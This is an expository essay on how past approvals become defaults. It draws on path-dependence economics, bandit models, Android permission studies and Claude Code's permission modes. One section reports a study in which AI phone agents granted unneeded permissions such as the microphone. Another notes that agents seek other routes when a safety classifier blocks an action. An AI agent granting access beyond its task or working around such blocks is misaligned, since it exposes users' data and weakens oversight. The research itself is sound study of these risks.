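# How past approvals of automated systems become the defaults for future requests

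## How an earlier yes can shape the next request

Automated systems often need a person's permission before they act. A phone app asks to use the camera, a coding agent asks to run a command, and a website asks to store cookies. Many of the answers also affect later requests, by changing what the system asks next, how it words the question, or whether it asks at all. Past approvals can therefore become defaults, which apply unless someone chooses otherwise. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each studied parts of this process, mostly while researching other subjects.

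Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is a program in which an AI model writes and runs code on the user's computer. Its documentation shows the prompt that appears before the agent runs a project's tests with the command `npm test`. The user can say yes, say no, switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead, or pick "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". A plain yes runs the tests once, and the prompt returns next time. If the user picks the "don't ask again" option, Claude Code writes a rule into a settings file, and test commands in that project then run without a prompt, even in later sessions. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also covers variants of the command that the user has not yet seen.

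Suppose the agent next tries to run the tests and build the program in a single command. Claude Code still prompts the user, because every part of a compound command needs permission. If the user chooses "don't ask again" a second time, Claude Code saves a rule only for the build, since the tests no longer need approval. The same choice for file edits expires sooner, when the session ends.

The approver is the person or body that answers a request. The framing is how the request is worded and timed, what it is grouped with, and what it is compared to, so a test command on its own and a test command bundled with a build are two framings. The default is what happens, or what form a request takes, if nobody chooses otherwise. A standing permission is an approval that the system stores and applies to later actions without asking again, and its scope is the set of actions, resources, purposes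 and times it covers. In the example, the standing permission changed the default for test commands from asking first to running them.

### Path dependence and lock-in

The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur did most to work out how early events can settle later outcomes. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) calls a process path dependent when its long-run outcome depends on which early events happened and, often, in what order. Shuffling a pack of cards is not path dependent, because after enough shuffles the original order stops mattering.

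In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver prefers left or right. At first people drive on both sides, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else uses it too. A dog in the road or the position of a traffic light may have given that side its lead, so knowing what drivers want would not have been enough to predict the result.

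In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert gives a numerical version of Arthur's model. Half of all buyers initially get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, and for the other half the payoffs are reversed. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. While the lead is small, each buyer chooses the technology they prefer. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even the buyers who initially preferred B get more from A, so everyone buys A from then on. The two types of buyer arrive in random order, so the lead fluctuates until one technology happens to get more than 20 adoptions ahead.

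Lock-in follows the crossing. It is a state that persists because leaving it is difficult or because nobody tries the alternatives any more. David describes it as a region that a system can leave only through an outside shock. A population can lock in to the best option available, to one exactly as good as the rest, or to a worse one. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) shows that an economy may settle on an inefficient technology and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not shift it.

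The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that this kind of lock-in happens much. In Puffert's account, they argued that people look ahead and coordinate, and that the owner of a better option can profit by getting others to switch to it. They also attacked the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies that gave the rival Dvorak layout an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most. Defenders of the idea replied that people often cannot know the payoffs until after lock-in.

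The objection partly holds for permission requests. A typist who wanted a different keyboard needed employers and typing schools to change too, but a user who dislikes a saved rule can usually delete it without anyone else's help. Users are therefore less likely to be stuck with a rule because it is hard to change. They may still keep it by default, because a standing permission removes the prompts that would have given them a chance to reconsider.

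### How strongly defaults and earlier agreement move people

A default can matter even when people are free to change it, because they leave it alone. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019) and estimated the average effect of a default at 0.68 standard deviations. That is large for this kind of research, though the effect varied widely across studies.

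Researchers argue more heatedly about nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice that leave all the options open. Defaults are one kind of nudge. In *Reply to Maier et al., Szaszi et al., and Bakdash and Marusich*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) restate the average effect from their meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, 0.43 standard deviations. That figure is not corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish results that come out as hoped. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this bias and got 0.04. A second team of critics got −0.01, although it counted defaults among the few exceptions to its doubts.

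The corrected averages are weaker evidence than they look. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive, and that both corrections assume the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. If that average is near zero, symmetry requires about as many nudges to backfire as to work, and nearly all of those that backfire must be unpublished. But a lopsided spread, with many weak nudges and a few strong ones, would produce the same published record without any unpublished backfires, and we cannot tell from the data which spread is correct.

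The average also combines very different interventions, and the blog Data Colada argues that a single mean over them has no useful meaning. For example, one cafeteria study of portion sizes contributed an effect of 3.08 standard deviations. Replication Index attributes this large effect to the study's measure, which gave everyone who finished the dish the same top score and so shrank the standard deviation used to calculate the effect. Counting the calories of the whole meal reduces the effect to about 0.8. A designer who presets an answer in a permission prompt can therefore expect it to sway some approvers, but would have to test that prompt to learn how many.

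People who have granted a small request become more willing to grant a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked householders in California to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawn. About 17 per cent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had first been asked to display a small sign about safe driving.

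Later experiments rarely found such a large effect. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of them in 1983, the average effect was small, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. The participants were also mostly answering a stranger and had a reputation for helpfulness to maintain. For someone responding to the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal, may well matter more than any wish to be consistent.

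The saved rule for test commands approves every matching command without asking the user again, so it works the same way whatever the user's state of mind. We therefore can't infer much about the effect of a saved approval from evidence that defaults and foot-in-the-door effects are modest.

### An urn with two framings

A small model helps separate the effects of history and popularity. Suppose a system can frame the same request in two ways. Framing A asks about one command at a time, and framing B asks about a batch. An urn starts with one ball for each framing. For every request, the system draws a ball at random, uses that framing and puts the ball back. It adds another ball of the same kind only if the approver says yes.

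In a simple urn model, the approver finds two framings, A and B, equally acceptable. The urn starts with one ball for each framing, a random draw decides which framing the next request uses, and each yes adds a ball for the framing approved. After a first yes to A, the next request uses A with probability 2/3, and after a second yes to A, with probability 3/4. The first three approved requests all use the same framing with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if a coin toss chose each framing.

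A framing with 70 per cent of the balls collects, on average, 70 per cent of the new ones, so the shares do not tend back towards half. They still settle, because each new ball changes them less as the urn fills. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the exact result that A's final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After 98 approvals the urn holds 100 balls, and there is about a one in five chance (20/99) that one framing has at least 90 of them, even though the approver never preferred it.

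This urn fits David's definition of path dependence, since a rerun would end somewhere else. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, reserves the term for processes in which the order of past outcomes also matters. That excludes the urn, where the next draw depends only on how many yeses each framing has collected. Order probably does matter with real approvers, because somebody who has just watched a command delete the wrong folder will read the next prompt differently.

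The dependence on early draws is also fragile. Pemantle describes a variant in which each draw adds many balls of the colour drawn and a few of the other. Even at 1,000 to 1, the shares end up at one half in the very long run. If a system keeps giving a little credit to the framing it did not use, the effect of its first answers will eventually fade.

If the approver says yes to A 70 per cent of the time and to B 80 per cent of the time, B's share goes to 100 per cent with probability one. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2008) proves this result for this kind of urn, analysed as a way of assigning patients to treatments in a clinical trial. The system keeps the framing that gets more yeses and drops the other, whether or not anyone means to persuade. This is selection by approval rather than path dependence, because B would win whatever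 the early answers were.

Early luck does affect how long the losing framing lasts. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the number of times A appears in *n* requests grows in proportion to *n* to the power 0.7/0.8, or 7/8. Its share therefore shrinks only as *n* to the power −1/8, and halving it takes about 2⁸ = 256 times as many requests, so a framing with a lucky start could still be appearing when the product is retired.

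The model also leaves out the reason for the extra yeses. B might get its 80 per cent because a batch is easier to understand or because a risky command is harder to spot in one, and the model adds a ball to the urn in either case.

### When one framing drops out for good

Many systems keep score and use the option with the better record instead of drawing lots. With the same approval rates, such a system might try each framing once and then always use whichever has the higher share of yeses, tossing a coin when the two tie. There are four possible combinations of answers to the first two requests.

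| First answers | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% | A stays for good |
| No to A, yes to B | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | B stays for good |
| Yes to both | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | Either can win |
| No to both | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | Coin tosses until somebody says yes; that framing then stays for good |

In the top row, B has no yeses in one attempt. A has one yes, so no run of refusals can bring its approval rate down to zero. If the approver turned A down nine times in a row, A's rate would still be 10 per cent while B's would be zero, and the system would go on using A. Two answers are therefore enough to make the system use the worse framing permanently. The 14 per cent is a minimum for the chance of this outcome, because starts with two refusals add another 2.8 percentage points (6 per cent × 0.7/1.5) and some of the starts with two yeses also lead to it.

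Someone who audited the log a year later would find that approvers accepted A about 70 per cent of the time and rejected B the only time it was tried. With a single trial of B, the evidence for A is weaker than it looks.

Computer scientists call this kind of rule greedy, and they call the general problem the multi-armed bandit, after a gambler choosing among slot machines. A longer trial period at the start lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because an option can do badly by chance several times in a row. One exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is to prove that the risk is greater than such a losing streak alone would suggest. Heavy use of the favourite doesn't necessarily correct the mistake either. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) includes a case in which the early data are misleading about every option except one, a "decoy". The decoy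 keeps performing as expected, so the rule never goes back to the others.

*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a simple repair, crediting each option with some imaginary trials before the scoring starts. If both framings begin with four imaginary yeses in four attempts, then after the unlucky opening A stands at 5 out of 5 and B at 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent. As A's score falls towards its true rate of 70 per cent, it drops below B's, and B gets another turn. A second refusal would leave B at 4 out of 6, about 67 per cent, and A might remain the preferred framing.

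Zhou and colleagues show that as the imaginary evidence grows, the chance of settling on a worse option falls exponentially, but the system spends longer on options it would do better to abandon. When only a limited number of requests remain, an occasional wrong commitment can do less harm than continual testing, so a designer may have sound reasons for accepting some lock-in.

In the 14 per cent case, the system loses about 100 approvals in every 1,000 requests by staying with A. The approver does not necessarily lose anything. If B gained its extra approvals by making a risky command harder to see, the approver benefited from the accident that removed B.

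### Three questions for every case

The urn and the greedy rule can both leave one framing in use nearly everywhere, but for different reasons, so a default's dominance does not show how it arose. One can test whether different early answers would have produced a different default by comparing users, teams or products that started from different answers. If they all end up with the same default, selection by approval, or plain merit, explains it better than history does. Evidence that people stick with their first choice does not by itself show that the first choice caused the later ones, since the same taste could explain them all.

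Some defaults are easier to revise than others. The saved rule for test commands is easy to revise. Claude Code lists such rules in a dialog, and if the user removes one, the change applies from the agent's next action. A default is hard to revise when many people or firms would have to abandon it together, which is the situation David and Arthur had in mind. Ease of revision also depends on whether anyone still sees the alternative. A setting that takes one click to change can last for years if nothing brings it to the approver's attention.

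Arthur deliberately left people who might steer a choice out of the model by assuming technologies that nobody owns or promotes. Permission requests have designers, many of whom want a particular answer. A high approval rate cannot show whether they chose the framing to get a yes, because a team may keep whichever prompt scored better without knowing why it did. Design documents, test plans and team goals are better evidence of intention. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intention, so a prompt that nobody designed to persuade may still count as manipulative.

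## Phone permissions: remembering the first answer and predicting the next

A phone's operating system controls which apps can read the user's location, contacts, text messages and other sensitive data. Until 2015, Android asked users installing an app to approve a list of every permission the app might ever use. Anyone who objected to one of them could only cancel the installation. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) cites research showing that few people read these lists and even fewer understood them.

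iPhones already asked for permission when an app first tried to use certain kinds of data, and Google adopted a similar model in Android 6.0. Under this model, called ask-on-first-use, the phone applies the user's first answer whenever the same app requests the same permission again. A yes therefore gives one app standing permission to use one kind of data. That permission isn't limited to a particular purpose or situation, so an app that gets the user's location to find a nearby café can later use it for advertising.

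Asking the user every time would not work because apps on the phones in the 2015 study used permissions about 213 times an hour, counting only those that most needed a user's judgement.

### What people wanted when researchers kept asking

For that study, Wijesekera and colleagues lent modified Android phones to 36 people for a week. The recruitment advertisement did not mention privacy. The phones logged 27 million permission requests and took occasional screenshots when an app used a sensitive permission. At the end of the week, participants looked at their own screenshots and said whether they would have blocked each request.

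Three quarters of all requests came when participants had no sign that the app was running, mostly while the screen was off. In one screenshot, a participant was playing Solitaire while Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where a phone is. Participants wanted to block 35 per cent of the 423 requests they judged from screenshots. The figure was 29 per cent when the app was visible and 43 per cent when it was not. Their most common reason for blocking a request was that the app did not seem to need the data.

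A second study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), directly tested how well a person's first answer predicted later ones. It followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, participants saw a prompt describing a request that an app had just made and said whether they would have allowed it. Some prompts repeated an app and permission that the person had already judged, so the researchers could treat the first answer as the phone's rule and count how often later answers matched it.

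Under ask-on-first-use, the first answer matched the median participant's later answers 84.6 per cent of the time. The older model, which allowed every request once an app was installed, matched only 25 per cent of the time, because participants wanted to refuse most requests. But apps made a sensitive request about every six seconds, so even a 15 per cent error rate would mean roughly 2,000 wrong decisions per person per day.

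The average also combines two very different groups. Fifty-three per cent of participants refused either more than nine requests in ten or fewer than one in ten, and their first answers matched 93.3 per cent of the time. The others took account of whether the app was visible, and their first answers matched only 64.5 per cent of the time.

The first group's high score is weak evidence about the first answer itself, because someone who refuses nearly everything will agree with almost any of their own answers, not only the first. Even in the second group, a good deal of the agreement is due to chance. The median member wanted to allow about 44 per cent of requests, and a person who allowed that share at random would match their first answer 51 per cent of the time (0.44² + 0.56²). People nearer either extreme would match more often.

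Wijesekera and colleagues regard 84.6 per cent as an upper bound. They counted a first answer only when the app obtained sensitive data, but Android also showed its first prompt for harmless checks, such as whether the phone had a GPS receiver. In their earlier data, 79 per cent of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. On a real phone, people therefore often set the rule for their location data by answering a request that would not have revealed their location.

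The participants' refusals also had no effect on their apps. If refusing had broken something, they would probably have refused less often, and the researchers expect that many habitual refusers would have become more selective. A participant's first answer would then have predicted the later ones less accurately.

An obvious fix is to ask twice, once for when the app is visible and once for when it is not. The two studies had different results on how much this helps. When participants in the 2015 study judged the same app and permission twice, their answers matched 51.3 per cent of the time, and 83.5 per cent when visibility was also the same. In the 2017 study, separating the two situations did not help, even for people who paid attention to visibility. The 2015 comparison uses only the requests that happened to repeat among each person's dozen or so screenshots, so the 2017 result deserves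 more weight. Visibility influenced people's answers, but so did other things, including which app they were using when another app made its request.

### One person, two defaults

Wijesekera and colleagues use Google Maps to show why the situation matters. Suppose a person is willing to let a map app read their location while it gives directions, but not while it runs unseen in the background. The app makes 40 requests, 10 during navigation and 30 from the background, close to the overall split in the 2015 study. Under ask-on-first-use, the person sees only one prompt.

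| When the first request comes | Answer | What happens to the other 39 requests |
|---|---|---|
| During navigation | Yes | The phone allows them all, including 30 that the person would refuse |
| In the background | No | The phone refuses them all, including 10 that the person would allow |

The two rows show the same preferences and the same 40 requests in a different order. This is path dependence even in Page's narrower sense, and one answer is enough to produce it, whereas the greedy rule needed at least two. But it affects only people whose answer depends on the situation. Somebody who would always refuse the map app ends up with a no in either row. In the 2017 study, early answers could therefore fix the outcome for roughly half the participants. For the other half, the default mostly reflected a settled preference.

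Mistaken refusals are also easier to notice than mistaken approvals. If the phone refuses location during navigation, the map stops working properly and the user has a reason to open the settings. Nothing appears to go wrong when the phone allows background access. In the 2015 study, Android's GPS icon appeared for only 0.04 per cent of location requests. Users will therefore correct mistaken refusals more often, so over time more of the stored answers will be approvals. Mistaken approvals are also harder to undo, since a user can grant access later but cannot take back data that an app has already collected.

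App developers influence which row applies to a user, because they decide when the app first asks. A developer who waits until the user taps "directions" is likely to get a yes. Google recommends asking at such moments, since people can then see what the permission is for. Under the original rule, though, that yes also gave the app access in the background. Wijesekera and colleagues also cite a study of iPhones in which people granted more requests when the developer had added an explanation. Neither the timing nor the explanation shows that a developer meant to steer users, because a developer who only wanted to be clear would do the same.

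### Approvals that expire

Apple and Google have since narrowed what a user's first approval covers. Both let users limit an app's location access to while they are using it, an option Android added in 2019. Apple added "Allow Once" for location the same year. In 2020, Android 11 introduced a similar one-time choice for location, the camera and the microphone, and began removing permissions from apps that the user had not opened for a few months. Google later extended this automatic reset to older versions of Android.

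The "while using" option lets the person in the map example say what they want. After a one-time grant, the app has to ask again, so an early yes no longer settles later requests. The automatic reset removes forgotten approvals, but it depends on when the person last opened the app. An app that someone opens every week can keep a background permission for years, even if they have forgotten granting it.

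Since Android 11, the system also stops showing an app's prompt for a permission after the user has denied it twice. This protects people from apps that keep asking, but two refusals at a bad moment set a default that the user can change only in the settings.

The 2015 data give a rough idea of how well splitting requests by visibility can work. Suppose a phone had allowed all 243 visible requests that participants judged and refused all 180 invisible ones. Unwanted access would have fallen by about half, from 149 requests to 71, but the phone would also have blocked about 102 background requests that participants wanted to allow. It would have made 173 mistakes in total, more than the 149 it would have made by allowing everything. Real users choose app by app and should do better than this blanket rule, though they still cannot allow one kind of background access and refuse another.

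With one-time grants, the phone prompts the user again instead of relying on a rule, so their value depends on whether people read the repeated prompts. If people become habituated to the prompts, they may keep approving them without reading.

### Predicting what the user would say

Another way to avoid repeated prompts is to predict the answers. Wijesekera and colleagues trained a classifier on their participants' decisions, using the type of permission, whether the requesting app was visible, which app was on screen and the person's earlier refusals. After 12 prompts per person, its predictions were 96.8 per cent accurate. Unlike ask-on-first-use, which applies the first answer to every later request, the classifier could vary its answers with the situation.

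*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that carry out tasks such as booking a flight. One task may require many pieces of personal data, and nobody can list them all in advance. The researchers asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data, participants could share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time, or never share it.

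The predictor combines two methods. The first, in-context learning, gives a language model a written description of the person, including their age group, attitude to privacy and past permission decisions, and asks it to predict the next one. The second, collaborative filtering, finds people who have given similar answers and predicts that this person will also agree with them on new requests. Wu and colleagues add the second method's most confident predictions to the language model's instructions as further examples, so one person's past approvals can help set another person's default. The language model tended to follow these predictions even when they were wrong.

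With no record of the person's own decisions, the predictor was right 66.9 per cent of the time. Adding their decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised this to 77.7 per cent, and the full record, from 4 to 16 tasks, raised it to 85.1 per cent. In the test data, 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were approvals, so a program that always shared the data would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the predictor without a history. But it would have protected privacy much less well, because it would have overridden every refusal, while the predictor without a history overrode about 31 per cent of them.

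Wu and colleagues also limited the test to "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45 per cent of participants' choices on average. They left out the hardest answers, in which participants had asked the assistant to check with them next time. An automatic answer is least appropriate for these people and situations, so the 85.1 per cent score does not show how well the predictor would do if it handled every request.

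### How many automatic approvals are unwanted

Wu and colleagues also report a precision of 92.8 per cent. Precision here is the share of automatic grants that match what the person said, so about 7 in every 100 grants do not match.

The predictor granted 15.2 per cent of the requests that people wanted to refuse (about 352 of 2,319) and 85.2 per cent of those they wanted to allow (about 4,468 of 5,244). The unwanted grants were only about 7 per cent of all grants, mainly because these participants approved so many requests. That figure does not count requests the predictor wrongly refused.

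With the same predictor, a larger share of automatic grants would be unwanted in a more reluctant group. If people wanted to refuse 60 per cent of requests, as in the 2017 phone study, and the predictor's two error rates stayed the same, 100 requests would produce about 34 wanted grants and 9 unwanted ones, so about 21 per cent of automatic grants would be unwanted.

A stricter predictor answers only the requests it is confident about and asks the user about the rest. With a high confidence threshold, Wu and colleagues' predictor was 94.4 per cent accurate but answered only about a quarter of the requests. A designer who wants few mistakes therefore has to keep most of the prompts.

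Even a correct prediction can repeat a user's mistake. Some questions in the study asked about sharing data that the task did not require. When participants wrongly believed that this data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78 per cent of the time. The predictor was judged by whether it matched people's choices, so repeating such a mistake would count as a correct prediction.

### When the questions stop

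When a predictor answers for the user, it stops collecting the answers that could correct it. Suppose it estimates the chance of a yes as (yeses + 1)/(answers + 2) and stops asking once the estimate reaches 90 per cent. It will stop after eight answers if all of them are yes, because (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) is 0.9.

A user who wants to allow this kind of request 70 per cent of the time, with each answer independent of the others, has about a 6 per cent chance (0.7⁸) of answering yes to the first eight. If that happens, the predictor starts granting every request, and about 30 in every 100 grants are unwanted. None of these mistakes enters the record, so the estimate stays at 90 per cent. If the system also counts its own grants as approvals, the estimate reaches 99 per cent after another 90 requests, although the user has given no new answers.

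Here the answers stop altogether, whereas the greedy rule in the urn section stopped trying one framing but still received answers to the other. Asking the user only when the predictor is unsure does not solve this, because the predictor's mistakes in the example are made with high confidence.

Occasional checks would help. If the system asked about one automatic grant in 20, chosen at random, this user's first refusal would come after about 67 requests on average. That refusal would usually pull the estimate back below 90 per cent, and the system would start asking again. The drawback is that the user would see extra prompts and find most of them unnecessary.

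Wijesekera and colleagues propose a panel where users can review and change the predictor's decisions, and Wu and colleagues also call for ways to revoke permissions and give feedback. These controls help only once people notice a problem. Researchers in the phone studies found the mistakes only because they kept asking users after the first answer. An ordinary phone that asks only on first use would have had no record of them.

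### Approvals given out of fatigue

Prediction also depends on the assumption that earlier approvals express what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the permissions questions. Of these, 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

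Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or a deadline, and that a tool should not treat repetition alone as a wish to approve the same thing in future. A saved command rule, like the one for test commands in Claude Code, at least records that the user chose to stop being asked, whereas a predictor infers that choice from a series of clicks.

In the same survey, 31.8 per cent said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. This may reflect trust calibration rather than fatigue, which means the users were adjusting their scrutiny to the system's actual record. A user with good reason to trust an agent and a user too tired to read its requests can leave identical logs. The survey cannot establish how common each case is, because it relies on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may not notice how little they read.

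Wu and colleagues asked people about privacy before the test and warned them that the assistant might request unnecessary data, so their answers were probably more considered than most clicks on real prompts. A predictor trained on a tired user's log could also be 85 per cent accurate, but it would be predicting which prompts the user clicks through without much thought.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Approving one of these requests is probably better evidence of what a user wants than approving the fortieth request to read a file. A predictor could give such answers more weight, or ignore approvals that arrive too quickly for anyone to have read the prompt.

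### Phone agents that press "Allow"

Some AI agents now operate a phone's screen, tapping buttons as a person would. When a permission prompt appears during a task, the agent may answer it. If the phone stores the answer, that one tap can create a standing permission that the user never saw.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tests how agents handle such prompts. The researchers gave four models from 2025 and early 2026 67 ordinary tasks in five apps, such as setting an alarm. At the third step of each task, they replaced the screen with a permission prompt. Some prompts requested a permission the task needed, such as notifications for the alarm. Others requested one it did not need, such as the microphone, so that the user could stop the alarm by voice. They tested each model on every task with four levels of request, for a total of 1,072 trials.

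The table shows how often the models pressed "Allow", first with their normal instructions and then with instructions to work through whether the task strictly required the permission.

| Model | Needed, normal | Not needed, normal | Needed, with check | Not needed, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
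| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

The models that granted the most unnecessary permissions also granted the most necessary ones. The models differed partly in how readily they pressed "Allow" and partly in how well they told the two kinds of request apart. The step-by-step check nearly eliminated unnecessary grants, but it also led the models to refuse most of the necessary permissions. A shorter reminder worked better for Gemini, which still granted 94 per cent of necessary requests while its unnecessary grants fell to about 23 per cent. With the same reminder, GPT-5 granted only 35 per cent of necessary requests.

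As with the map app, the answer depended on when the request appeared. In one experiment, the calendar app requested the user's contacts, and the stated reason was to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. Agents granted this request in 6 of 41 trials while working in a music app and in 43 of 56 while working in the calendar. The name of the app also mattered. During calendar tasks, agents granted 26 of 32 requests from the calendar but none of 32 otherwise identical requests from the music app.

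The prompts were artificial and covered only five apps, so these rates may not carry over to everyday use. But the experiments show that an agent's answer can depend on what it is doing when the prompt appears. With ask-on-first-use, the phone would apply that answer to the app's later requests, including those made when no agent is running. A predictor that learned from the phone's log would count the agent's approvals as the user's own unless its data identified who pressed the button.

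*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* suggests having a separate component approve clear, low-risk permission requests and refer the rest to the user. The researchers have not tested this design. It would bring back some of the prompts that people use an agent to avoid.

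## Claude Code: saved approvals and a new default

Claude Code, the coding agent from the first example, lets people store much broader approvals than a phone, which stores one answer for each app and permission. These stored approvals change later requests on each user's own computer. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, also used the record of what people had approved as a reason to stop prompting them by default, which changed later requests across the whole product.

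### From one yes to no prompts

Claude Code does much of its work through shell commands, which are lines of text that make a computer run a program. The table lists the ways to approve them, from narrowest to widest.

| Step | What the user does | What runs without a further prompt | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single approval | Chooses "Yes" | That one command | The command ends |
| Saved approval | Chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" | Matching commands anywhere in the project | The user deletes the rule |
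| Hand-written rule | Adds a rule such as `Bash(python:*)` to a settings file | Any command that starts Python | The user deletes the rule |
| Auto mode | Switches mode | Whatever the rules or a classifier let through | The user switches mode or the session ends |
| Bypass mode | Starts a session with prompts turned off | Nearly everything | The user switches mode or the session ends |

Anthropic limits which approvals a user can save. The "don't ask again" option appears only if the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow, so some prompts offer only a one-time yes. Users can add a comment to a one-time yes or a no, for instance to tell the agent to leave a certain folder alone. They can't add one to the option that saves a rule, which can last indefinitely, so a yes with conditions applies to only one command.

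Rules that users write themselves have no such limit. The rule `Bash(python:*)` permits almost anything, because it lets the agent use the Bash shell to run Python programs it has written, including ones that delete files or send data over the network. A team can also store its permission settings alongside its code, so a new colleague starts with permissions that somebody else granted.

A permission mode changes the default for a whole session. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. File reads and edits inside the project mostly skip this review. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gets the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

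People can also enter auto mode while approving something else. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a prompt for a shell command may include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and changes the mode for the rest of the session. A user can also ask the agent to propose a plan before it changes any code. The usual options are then "Yes, and use auto mode", "Yes, manually approve edits" and "No, keep planning". The first option approves the plan and also determines who will review the steps that carry it out.

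Anthropic also displays a tip about auto mode above ordinary command prompts. Users see both the tip and the extra option just as a prompt has interrupted them, when an offer of fewer prompts is most attractive. Anthropic is deliberately steering users, but it does so openly, and towards a way of handling requests rather than towards approving a particular command.

### What users had approved by mid-2026

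Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The approval rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent, even though saved rules should have lowered it. When someone saves a rule for a command they always approve, that command stops producing prompts, so a larger share of the remaining prompts should be for doubtful commands. The rate may have risen because users became less attentive, the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or the people who refused most often moved to another mode. Anthropic does not separate these explanations, so the rise is not in itself evidence that people were paying less attention.

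The August article also reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands by hand, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic regards as essentially equivalent.

It is unclear whether the last two percentages are shares of all active users or only of those with hand-made rules. In the first case, 48 in 100 active users had a rule broad enough to permit nearly anything, and hardly anyone who wrote rules kept to narrow ones. In the second, about 24 in 100 active users had such a broad rule (48 per cent of 49.5 per cent). Even the lower figure is substantial, and these users may believe they are still reviewing the agent's commands because they see prompts for some of them.

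Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, although a fairly small group of heavy users could account for many of these sessions.

The 97 per cent approval rate excludes commands that ran under a saved rule or in bypass mode, because users saw no prompt for them. It therefore leaves out much of what users had agreed to let the agent do.

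### How the figures became a reason for a new default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview. Claude Code then asked for approval before every file write and shell command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". The engineering article from the same month gives approval fatigue as the main reason for an alternative, and some users had been turning the prompts off.

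On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its paid individual plans and its Team plan would start in auto mode from 14 August. In comparing the two kinds of review, it argued that a rate as high as 97 per cent suggests many users approve by reflex. It described the broad rules in people's settings files as another example of the same pattern. Anthropic also stopped charging these subscribers for the extra computing that the classifier uses.

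In October, the company said it would extend the new default to most of its other Claude apps on these plans. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, both in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. The exceptions include scripts that run with no user present and organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

So some users' approvals changed the default for others. Unless they had already chosen a mode, people who had read every prompt and refused one in ten got the same new default as people who had approved everything. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a research system that makes this adjustment separately for each person. When the researchers simulated a permissive user with a 95 per cent approval rate, the system inferred that this user wanted fewer check-ins and let low-risk plans go ahead without approval. Security-sensitive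 files still triggered a check. This design lets a cautious user keep the prompts that other people have tired of, but it also treats a tired user's clicks as a preference, the mistake that Salerno and colleagues warn about.

People at Anthropic decided on the change, and they had reasons besides the approval rate. The company wanted its agents to work for hours without stopping, and it reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). These customers chose the mode themselves, so they may have been busier to begin with. In *Running auto mode in production*, a company article about customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default.

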